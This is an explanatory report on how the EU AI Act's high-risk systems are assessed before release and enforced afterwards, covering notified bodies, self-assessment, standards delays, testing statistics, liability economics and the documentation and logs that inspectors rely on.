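# Checking high-risk AI after release: enforcement by national authorities, documentation and third-party testing

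## Two stages of control: before release and after

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk AI systems*, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Control of these systems comes in two stages. The maker must show before release that the system meets the Act's requirements, and national authorities can check it again once it is on the market. The second stage, which lawyers call *ex-post enforcement*, covers all checks, orders and penalties after release.

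The arrangement goes back to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published for consultation on 19 February 2020. Section 5.F of the paper proposed a prior conformity assessment for high-risk applications, meaning testing, inspection or certification before sale, possibly with checks of the algorithms and the training data. This assessment would be "without prejudice" to later monitoring and enforcement by national authorities, so an authority could still investigate a system that had passed.

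To enable checks after release, the Commission asked for adequate documentation of each application and, "where appropriate", a possibility for "third parties such as competent authorities" to test it. It said such controls may matter most where fundamental rights are at risk, because those risks depend on context. A laboratory can find out before sale whether a brake stops a car within the required distance. But whether a program that ranks job applicants discriminates depends on who applies, what the employer asks it to look for and how far the recruiter trusts the ranking, and nobody can observe these things when the program is assessed before release. The Commission likewise said that how face recognition in public places affects rights depends on the purpose, context and scope of its use.

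Section 5.F also gives two lesser reasons for not relying only on checks before release. Some systems keep learning in use and may need repeated assessments. Some requirements are also not suited to checking in advance; the Commission's example was the duty to give users information.

### What the consultation brought in

The public consultation ran until 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 replies. According to the European Commission's final report, *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), 62% of respondents supported combining checks before and after release, while only 3% wanted checks after release alone. External assessment of high-risk applications was chosen by 28%, and self-assessment before release by 21%. These shares add up to 114%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one answer. The respondents were also self-selected, and the percentages exclude those who skipped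 the question.

Businesses and civil society organisations disagreed over who should carry out the assessment. Businesses preferred to assess themselves and feared a burdensome procedure. Civil society organisations wanted independent bodies and their own experts involved, and worried that authorities would lack the resources for the job. There was more agreement on products that undergo important changes during their lifetime, with 77% in favour of considering a risk assessment procedure for them.

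The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, responded on 29 June 2020. EDPS (2020) welcomed ex-post enforcement but considered the Commission's version too limited. It said authorities should do more than check documents and test applications. They might also need to check whether a system can explain how it reaches its decisions, and what tests the developer ran to make sure the training data were adequate. This adds less than it seems to, since a record of those tests would itself be a document, but it would require authorities to judge the quality of the developer's work as well as confirm that the documents exist.

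The Commission and the EDPS disagreed outright about systems that learn in operation. The Commission had written that nobody could have prevented or anticipated the outcome of such learning at the design stage. The EDPS replied that developers should allow for bias in operational data from the start, and that they can and must measure and correct it during use just as they do during development. The Commission's view implies that a harmful pattern that emerges in use is nobody's design fault and that only later checks can catch it, while the EDPS's view makes the developer responsible for it at both stages.

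The opinion also warns about duplication, because EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data. A system might pass that check and fail the new one, or the reverse. *Input on the European Commission White Paper "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), also favours control both before and after release. It combines certification before use with a law to enable EU inspections and investigations.

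### A model borrowed from product safety

The Commission took this system from existing EU product law, and the White Paper refers to the general rules of 2008 on conformity assessment. For products such as toys, lifts and radio equipment, lawmakers set essential requirements in general terms, and standards bodies translate them into technical specifications. A manufacturer who follows the officially published specifications is presumed to conform to the requirements. The manufacturer compiles a file, signs a declaration, affixes the CE marking and may then sell throughout the Union. Unlike medicines, these products do not need a licence from a public body first. Once products are on sale, national *market surveillance authorities* can take them from the shelves, examine them and order them off the market.

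For control after release, the AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which should apply "in its entirety" according to *Recital 156* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act. The recital adds that the authorities should have the powers of both laws. *European Union*, a guide for lawyers from Global Legal Post, explains that legislators saw AI as an engineering technique inside products, so it was natural to regulate access to the market.

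Product surveillance suits an AI component in a lift better than a program that ranks people. Defects in a lift are usually noticeable, whereas a rejected applicant may never learn that software put her at the bottom of a list. The European Commission acknowledges on its introductory page to the law, *AI Act*, that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring. Inspectors have always relied on accidents and complaints to decide where to look. These signals are weaker for software that ranks people, so inspectors have to rely more on records and tests.

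### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways, one of which is through its use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring are all covered. A provider may conclude that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but it must document that assessment before release and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

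The other route to high-risk status covers AI systems that are safety components of products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or are themselves such products, if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, narrowed this route. Software used only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer qualifies as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that section. The laws for each sector impose the AI requirements instead.

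### One system from design to inspection

Suppose a software firm builds a program that ranks CVs and sells it to a supermarket chain. The firm is the *provider*, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The chain is the *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses the system under their own authority for non-personal purposes.

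During design, the firm must manage risks, look after the quality of its training data and write the *technical documentation*, which shows how it built and tested the system. It then carries out the *conformity assessment*, in which it shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment software, the firm does this itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can at present require a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national "notifying authority" has designated to assess conformity. Once satisfied that the system complies, the firm signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, registers the program in an EU database and releases it.

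From then on, the chain must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the program. The firm must carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and reviewing data on how the program performs, and must report serious incidents. The market surveillance authority can inspect, and if it finds a breach, it can order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the program. It does not have to wait for the firm to report anything. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* explains that any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the authority.

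If the chain substantially modifies the program or resells it under its own name, the chain becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original firm must then hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. A supplier whose system was not originally high-risk can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that customers must not turn it into a high-risk system.

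A notified body will often assess surgical software before release. Afterwards, the authority that already oversees medical devices normally does the surveillance, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of Article 74 allows a Member State to designate another. For certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company, the Commission's AI Office replaces the national authority.

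### Three meanings of "third party"

The phrase "third party" is confusing in this field because people use it for different actors. In product law, a third-party conformity assessment is done by a notified body, which the provider normally chooses and pays. The assessment comes before release, although the body may return later to audit. In the sentence from the White Paper, the third party is a public authority, which is independent of the provider and can issue orders based on its tests. Among AI researchers, third-party testing usually means testing by academics, journalists or private auditors. They can publish their findings, but the Act gives them no right of access to a system and no power to have it changed.

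The Commission's words "such as" left room for testers other than authorities but didn't name any. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council filled a small part of this gap by allowing the AI Office to appoint independent external experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. An academic appointed this way works for the authority and, for that job, has a standing that an outside academic testing the same system lacks.

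### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. Six days before the first of these dates, the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers gave as their reasons that technical standards were late and that Member States had been slow to set up their authorities. The main dates, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for 2030, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF)'s *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and the Omnibus itself, are these:

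| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules begin; authorities start enforcing the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition begins, on sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse material |
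| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for older AI components of the EU's large border, visa and justice databases |

In 2020 the EDPS suggested that good documentation could raise protection until a full system of prior verification was ready. However, the Omnibus postponed both the documentation and the verification.

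Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that this rule applies by "type and model". So if the firm in the example lawfully sells a single copy of its program in November 2027, it may keep selling the program to new customers in 2029 without a conformity assessment, provided the design stays the same. A significant change triggers all the duties, including the assessment.

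Product law offers a justification for this exemption, since it would be harsh to make a manufacturer recertify a machine that was lawful when it first went on sale. This reasoning fits software less well, because another copy costs almost nothing and a firm therefore has a strong incentive to release a version before the deadline. But few companies leave a program unchanged for years, and every redesign risks ending the exemption. The size of the gap in coverage will depend on what authorities accept as a significant change, and on whether they can detect one in a system whose provider has never had to compile a technical file. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public bodies must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed.

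Since 2 August 2026, authorities have been able to enforce the first eight prohibitions, the transparency rules and the softer duty to support AI literacy among staff, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The ninth prohibition became enforceable on 2 December 2026, as did the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems that were already on the market before August. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the prohibitions and transparency rules for systems from the same provider as the underlying model and for those built into the largest platforms and search engines, the EDPS enforces them for EU institutions, and national authorities enforce them for the rest. An authority can now act against an employer that runs emotion recognition on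 its staff for no medical or safety reason, because that is prohibited, but it cannot yet use the Act to demand the technical documentation of a CV-ranking program.

Other laws cover part of the interval. EDPS (2026) reminded members of the European Parliament in March that data protection authorities were regulating AI through guidance and enforcement before the Act was final. A rejected applicant who suspects the software is to blame can already complain to one of these authorities about how her personal data was used.

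## Conformity assessment before release, and what it cannot show

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the reason a system counts as high-risk determines who assesses it before release. The table combines *Article 43*, from the European Commission's online edition of the Act, with the product rules that the Omnibus rewrote in July 2026, as they appear on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database.

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
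|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, harmonised standards applied in full | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Provider or notified body |
| Biometrics, standards missing or applied only in part | Annex VII | Notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions | Annex VII, where it applies | Market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
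| The other seven areas of Annex III | Annex VI | Provider |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, with AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |
| Products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Set by the law for each sector | Depends on the sector |

### The provider's own check

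Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, satisfies Article 17 of the Act. It also verifies that the technical documentation shows the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, which include data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it checks that its design process for the AI system and its monitoring after release match the documentation.

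The firm with the CV-ranking program therefore has its own staff check its file. They can rely on the tests the firm ran during development, because Annex VI does not require new ones. No outsider sees the file unless an authority later asks for it. The procedure also produces no certificate that could expire. The firm must keep monitoring the program, but as long as nobody substantially modifies it, the firm can sell it for ten years based on the first assessment.

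The European Commission's *Recital 125* explains why the legislators trusted providers this far. Professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, but the risks here are different. An organisation that knows how to test a pressure valve may know little about how to test whether a ranking program disadvantages older women. The recital therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas later, taking into account how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. Evidence of how well self-assessment prevents harm will have to come largely from checks after release, and the duties those checks would enforce do not begin until December 2027.

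### Assessment by a notified body

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and submits documentation of its quality system and of each AI system. The notified body examines both. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It may demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have failed.

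If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If the training data fall short, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the company periodically and may test the certified systems again during those audits. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products under Annex I, and the notified body can extend them after a reassessment. If the notified body finds that a system no longer complies, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

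Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks whether assessors are competent. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, they argue that a single inspection is inconclusive when a system keeps learning or its inner workings are opaque. The assessor therefore has to examine how the organisation handles unexpected behaviour, and return later to check whether it follows its own procedures. Annex VII largely provides for this, but Annex VI has no equivalent. Among the uses in Annex III, the Annex VII procedure is compulsory only for biometrics, and only when standards are missing or the provider hasn't fully applied them.

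When a biometric system is intended for a police force or an asylum authority, the market surveillance authority assesses it in place of a notified body. This removes the commercial relationship between assessor and provider, but the authority may later have to investigate a system it approved.

The other group is systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. Under Article 75(1e), which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, the AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment these systems need before release. The provider applies to the Commission, which has a notified body do the assessment on its behalf and can withdraw the task at once if the body performs badly. This will affect few systems, mostly biometric ones, because Annex I products stay with national authorities even when they are built on the company's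 own model. One example is an emotion-recognition service that a large AI company builds on its own model.

### AI inside regulated products

For products in Section A of Annex I, the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of the procedure set by the product's own law, so the manufacturer doesn't need two separate assessments. The depth of the check therefore depends on laws mostly written without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures product by product and found that several include no examination of the manufacturer's quality system.

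The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have required assessors to examine the quality system, but would have dropped their duty to examine the technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that, in some cases, an assessor could then have approved the organisation without ever assessing the AI system. The final law requires the assessor to examine both the quality system and the technical documentation, and to return for periodic audits.

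Some product laws allow a manufacturer to skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards, as with certain boats. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The Omnibus clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

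Another gap remains for custom-made medical devices. AI in a product is high-risk only if the law governing that product requires a third-party assessment, and medical-device law exempts most custom-made devices, including some in the higher risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where an error could kill the patient. Because this software needs no third-party assessment, none of the Act's high-risk requirements apply to it. They call this a failure of legislative design.

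### Standards that are still late

The Act's requirements are broad. A high-risk system must, for instance, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. *Harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, give providers more precise criteria. As with other products, a provider that follows an officially published standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities must assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide*, 2025). If no suitable standard is available, the Commission can adopt *common specifications* that have the same effect.

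The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, missed that date. They put a draft on quality management out for public comment in October 2025, and at that point aimed to have the main standards ready towards the end of 2026. The standards were still late in July 2026, when the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed to start those duties only once standards and guidance were available. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

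While the standards are delayed, every provider of a biometric system must go to a notified body. A provider of recruitment software may assess itself with or without standards, but without them it must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means.

Even finished standards will leave some questions open. Engineers can agree on how to measure the difference between the shortlisting rates of men and women, but they have no particular authority to decide how large a difference the law should tolerate. If they set a limit anyway, the presumption of conformity gives it legal weight.

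### Too little time to appoint assessors

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to a national notifying authority, which checks its competence and independence and reports the designation to the Commission and the other Member States. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Germany intends to use its existing structures for product law, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*. The Bundesnetzagentur is the country's network regulator and acts as the notifying authority for radio equipment. Under the Omnibus, a designation covers only specified kinds of AI. A body might be competent for emotion recognition and for systems that process images, but not for generative AI.

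Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned before the final vote on the Omnibus that almost two years had passed "largely unused". It expected designation to begin only after further EU and national rules were in place, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and then assess all the medical AI that needs it by August 2028. Team-NB's members have a commercial interest in quick and simple designation, but experience with the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 supports their warning. Organisations could apply for designation under that regulation from November 2017, and the first was designated in January 2019. In 2023, lawmakers postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because the notified bodies could not keep up.

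The Omnibus partly addresses the concern. Organisations already designated under product law may assess the AI requirements if the notifying authority has checked that they meet certain conditions, such as independence and AI expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can use a single application for both laws where the product law provides for one. But according to the recitals, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for products begin. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying. It is therefore unclear whether a body that applies in January 2028 and waits a year for its designation could keep assessing the AI requirements in the meantime.

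### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have often criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers. A notified body that is too strict may lose customers to a more lenient one. The best-known failure of such an assessment comes from medical devices.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its file. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and March 2010, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. The French health authority discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected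 the factory after reports that unusually many implants were rupturing.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. On 16 February 2017, in case C-219/15, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The Court also said that notified bodies exist to protect the final recipients of devices, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. In June 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

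Lawmakers have since tightened the rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits, but none of them has to be unannounced. The notified body must run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Similarly, in *Schmitt*, the notified body had to investigate further only once it had a reason for suspicion. PIP's assessor had no such reason, because the company's paperwork was in order.

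An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way assessors are hired, paid and checked strongly affects how accurately they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors the researchers assigned at random. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors chosen by the factories reported many of them as just below the legal limit when their true emissions were higher. The assigned auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result does not show which change mattered most. The experiment also concerned pollution,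 which is easier to measure than discrimination by an AI system.

The AI Act adopts part of this arrangement for systems the AI Office supervises. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, but the provider still pays that body directly. Other providers that need a private notified body normally choose and pay it themselves.

### The case for self-assessment

Supporters of self-assessment can point out that PIP had an outside assessor for over a decade, and that a public authority exposed the fraud. If outside assessors can't reliably catch deception, it may make more sense to hold the provider fully responsible, keep the first check cheap and spend public money on inspections after release. Most ordinary products in the EU, including most electrical appliances, are already sold on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity.

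The provider also knows its system best. An outsider would need months to learn what the developers of a CV-ranking program already know about its data and weak points, and would have to learn it again after each major update. There are few notified bodies, so requiring outside assessment for all of Annex III would create a queue, and the cost and delay would probably hurt small companies most.

The strongest argument comes from the White Paper itself. If discrimination depends on which employer uses the program and who applies, a notified body that examines the program in advance will not see it either. An outside assessor could still notice that a provider had never tested for bias, or had tested on unsuitable data. Self-assessment leaves such failures for the market surveillance authority to find. How well self-assessment protects people therefore depends on how likely providers think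 it is that an inspector will read the file.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, this means a change in the system's intended purpose or a change that may affect whether it complies, such as a new software architecture. Changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and assessed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

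When a notified body is involved, the provider must report planned changes to it, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A provider that assesses itself makes this decision alone, and a new assessment costs it money.

CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose series on the Act had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, tries out the rule on a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff later use it to judge existing employees for promotion, feed it attendance data and performance reviews, and add a function that analyses video recordings. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification. It is less sure about smaller ones:

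- The retailer uses the same program for all its vacancies, including senior ones.
- It retrains the program every so often on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath with a newer version.

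The changed weights could alter who gets an interview even if the code stays the same. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on the first assessment, since a change that the provider planned for and assessed is less likely to count. CERRE notes that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the scope of that assessment. A broad scope spares the provider later assessments, but if it covers almost anything a customer might do, the original tests provide little evidence about any particular use.

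Risk can also increase without a substantial modification of any single system. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and its scores feed into a second that advises on anaesthesia and a third that sets the sensitivity of the ward alarms. The first system's vendor releases an update, described in advance in the system's documentation, that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a "high" score now means something slightly different from what it meant when the other vendors tested their products. The ward alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed them, and Article 43 does not clearly require anyone to assess the four systems together.

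### What a clean test leaves open

If an assessor tests a system on 3,000 cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. When each case has the same probability *p* of failing and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. For 3,000 cases, the result is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Any failure rate below that would produce no failures in more than one such test in twenty, so the test cannot rule it out at the usual 95% confidence level. In a million decisions, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the assessor would need to test about three million cases and find no failures.

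A test with no failures rules out less for small groups. If 150 of the 3,000 test cases concern applicants with a disability, finding no failures among them is still compatible with a failure rate of 2% for that group. The test also rules out less if the cases are not independent. An assessor who takes 300 real CVs and makes ten slightly different versions of each has 3,000 files, but may learn little more from them than from the original 300.

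In recruitment, a single decision also rarely reveals a failure. Nobody can tell from one rejected CV that the program disadvantages women, so the assessor has to compare groups. If the program really shortlists 20% of men and 18% of women with equivalent qualifications, an assessor needs about 6,000 CVs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A provider with a few hundred test CVs could honestly report that it found no significant difference.

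All these calculations assume that the people who encounter the system later resemble the people in the test. When they don't, more testing before release does not help. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked a commercial program that warns American hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the program scored 0.63. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. The study does not show how much of the gap in scores came from different patients and how much from different ways of measuring success, but the hospital could not have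 learned its own score from the developer's tests.

The CV-ranking program's data may change because applicants start to write their CVs with a chatbot, and the wording the program learned to reward then no longer distinguishes them. Recruiters may also use the program differently over time. A recruiter who reads every application in the first month may open only the top ten by the sixth, which removes most of the human oversight described in the file. If the system learns from the recruiter's choices, it can reinforce them. Jacobs and colleagues warn that such feedback can make a system increasingly biased, and that procedures designed to catch faults in physical production may fail to detect it.

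### Why economists recommend both stages

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard argument for combining safety rules set in advance with liability for harm in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In his model, companies decide how much to spend on preventing accidents. A regulator can require a minimum, but it does not know how dangerous each company's activity is, so it must set the same minimum for everyone. The threat of damages makes companies act on what they know about their own risks, but it is too weak if victims often fail to sue or the company could not pay in full.

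Suppose that extra bias testing costs a provider €200,000 and reduces the chance of a €10 million harm from 10% to 5%. The testing is worth doing, because it prevents €500,000 of harm on average. But if only one case in five leads to a penalty, and the provider could pay no more than €3 million, the testing saves the provider only €30,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to do it. Making the testing compulsory solves this problem, but it also forces a second provider, whose software could do only €1 million of harm, to spend €200,000 to prevent €50,000 of harm. Shavell's solution is to set the compulsory minimum lower than it would be without liability, and to rely on liability to make the more dangerous companies do more than the minimum.

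Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, companies do not know exactly how much care a court will later expect, and this uncertainty can lead them to take too little. A minimum standard set in advance corrects the shortfall, but it should again be lower than a regulator would set without liability.

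The weak threat of lawsuits in Shavell's model fits hiring software well. A rejected applicant will not sue if she does not know that a program screened her out, which is a good reason to have rules that apply before release. The uncertainty in the other model also fits, until someone settles what "appropriate" accuracy means.

Shavell's assumption that companies know their own risks fits AI less well. A provider knows its training data but may not know that a retailer has started using its program for staff promotions. A penalty cannot make a company act on a risk it doesn't know about, but it can give the company a reason to find out. The economic models also treat care as a single decision made before any harm occurs. A software provider can correct a fault after release and send every customer the fix within days, which reduces the harm from discovering some problems in use. But the fault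 reaches every customer just as quickly, and an update does not undo earlier harm, such as a missed job.

The biggest difference is at the second stage. In both models, a court can expect more care than the regulator's minimum, whereas authorities under the AI Act mostly check the same requirements that the assessor checked before release, although they can also act against a compliant system that still presents a risk. Later enforcement therefore mainly raises the chance of being caught below the minimum, and the incentive to exceed it has to come from other laws. Jacobs and colleagues point out that CE marking does not protect a provider from product liability, and the EU's new rules on defective products, which expressly include software, cover products released after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under these rules for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for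 discrimination alone. If the CV-ranking program unfairly rejects an applicant, they would have to seek compensation under equality or data protection law.

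## Documentation and logs as evidence for later checks

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so the first outsider to read their files may be an inspector, years after release. By then the developers may have left and the system may have gone through several versions. The inspector depends on what the provider and its customers recorded at the time and kept.

The AI Act requires six main records for a high-risk system used in an Annex III area. The table follows Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act.

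| Record | Who keeps it | For how long | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider; also the EU representative of a provider based outside the EU | 10 years | How the provider built, tested and changed the system |
| Quality management records | Provider | 10 years | Whether the firm followed its own procedures |
| Instructions for use | Provider, within the technical documentation; importer | 10 years | What the provider told the deployer |
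| Declaration of conformity | Provider, importer and EU representative | 10 years | Who took responsibility, and for which system |
| Logs | Provider or deployer, to the extent that each controls them | At least 6 months | What the system did in a particular case |
| Entry in the EU database | Provider, who must keep it up to date | Article 49 sets no period | Which systems are on the market, and who answers for them |

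If a notified body assessed the system, the provider must also keep that body's decisions for ten years. Each Member State has to decide how the documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. The ten years start when the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service, and the Act defines placing on the market as the *first* supply. If the period starts with the first copy sold, the duty could end while customers are still using the system.

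### What the technical documentation contains

The provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists nine groups of information, starting with the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones.

The longest group covers development. The provider must explain the system's general logic, the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. The last of these matters in credit scoring because a program that predicts which borrowers will repay can rank people differently from one that predicts which will be profitable. The provider must also describe where the training data came from, how it selected, labelled and cleaned them, and which third-party models or tools it used. For testing, it must include the test data, the measures of accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts, the test logs, and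 all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

The remaining groups include the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is intended to be used on, the reasons for choosing the performance measures, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. They also include the risk management system, relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and the plan for monitoring it after release. The provider must also list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe in detail how it met the requirements.

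The manufacturer of a product under Section A of Annex I compiles a single file for the AI Act and the product's own law. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already protects people as well as the Act does. In those cases, the Commission may limit several of the Act's duties, including those on documentation and logs, so the file may become shorter.

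Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. The Omnibus extended this option to *small mid-caps*, companies that have just outgrown the SME category. These companies must all still provide the nine groups of information, but in less detail. Notified bodies must accept the form. The Act contains no such requirement for market surveillance authorities, which can ask any provider for all the information needed to demonstrate conformity. A small firm that sells credit-scoring software, which no notified body assesses, therefore cannot be sure that the form will satisfy an inspector.

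### Procedures, instructions and a signature

The quality management records set out who must approve a design change, how often the firm must test, how it must manage data and which managers are responsible for what. An inspector can compare them with the technical documentation. If the firm's procedure requires a bias test before every release but the documentation contains test reports only for versions 1 and 3, the firm either skipped the test for version 2 or lost the report.

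These duties also vary with the provider. A bank that develops its own scoring program meets most of the quality management requirements by following the governance rules in financial services law, so an inspector may have to look for the evidence in the bank's ordinary governance files. The Omnibus also lets SMEs without partner or linked companies comply with parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do.

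The instructions for use, which go to the deployer, must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. They must also explain the human oversight the system needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. After an incident, an inspector can use the instructions to help determine whether the provider failed to warn of a problem or the deployer didn't heed the warning.

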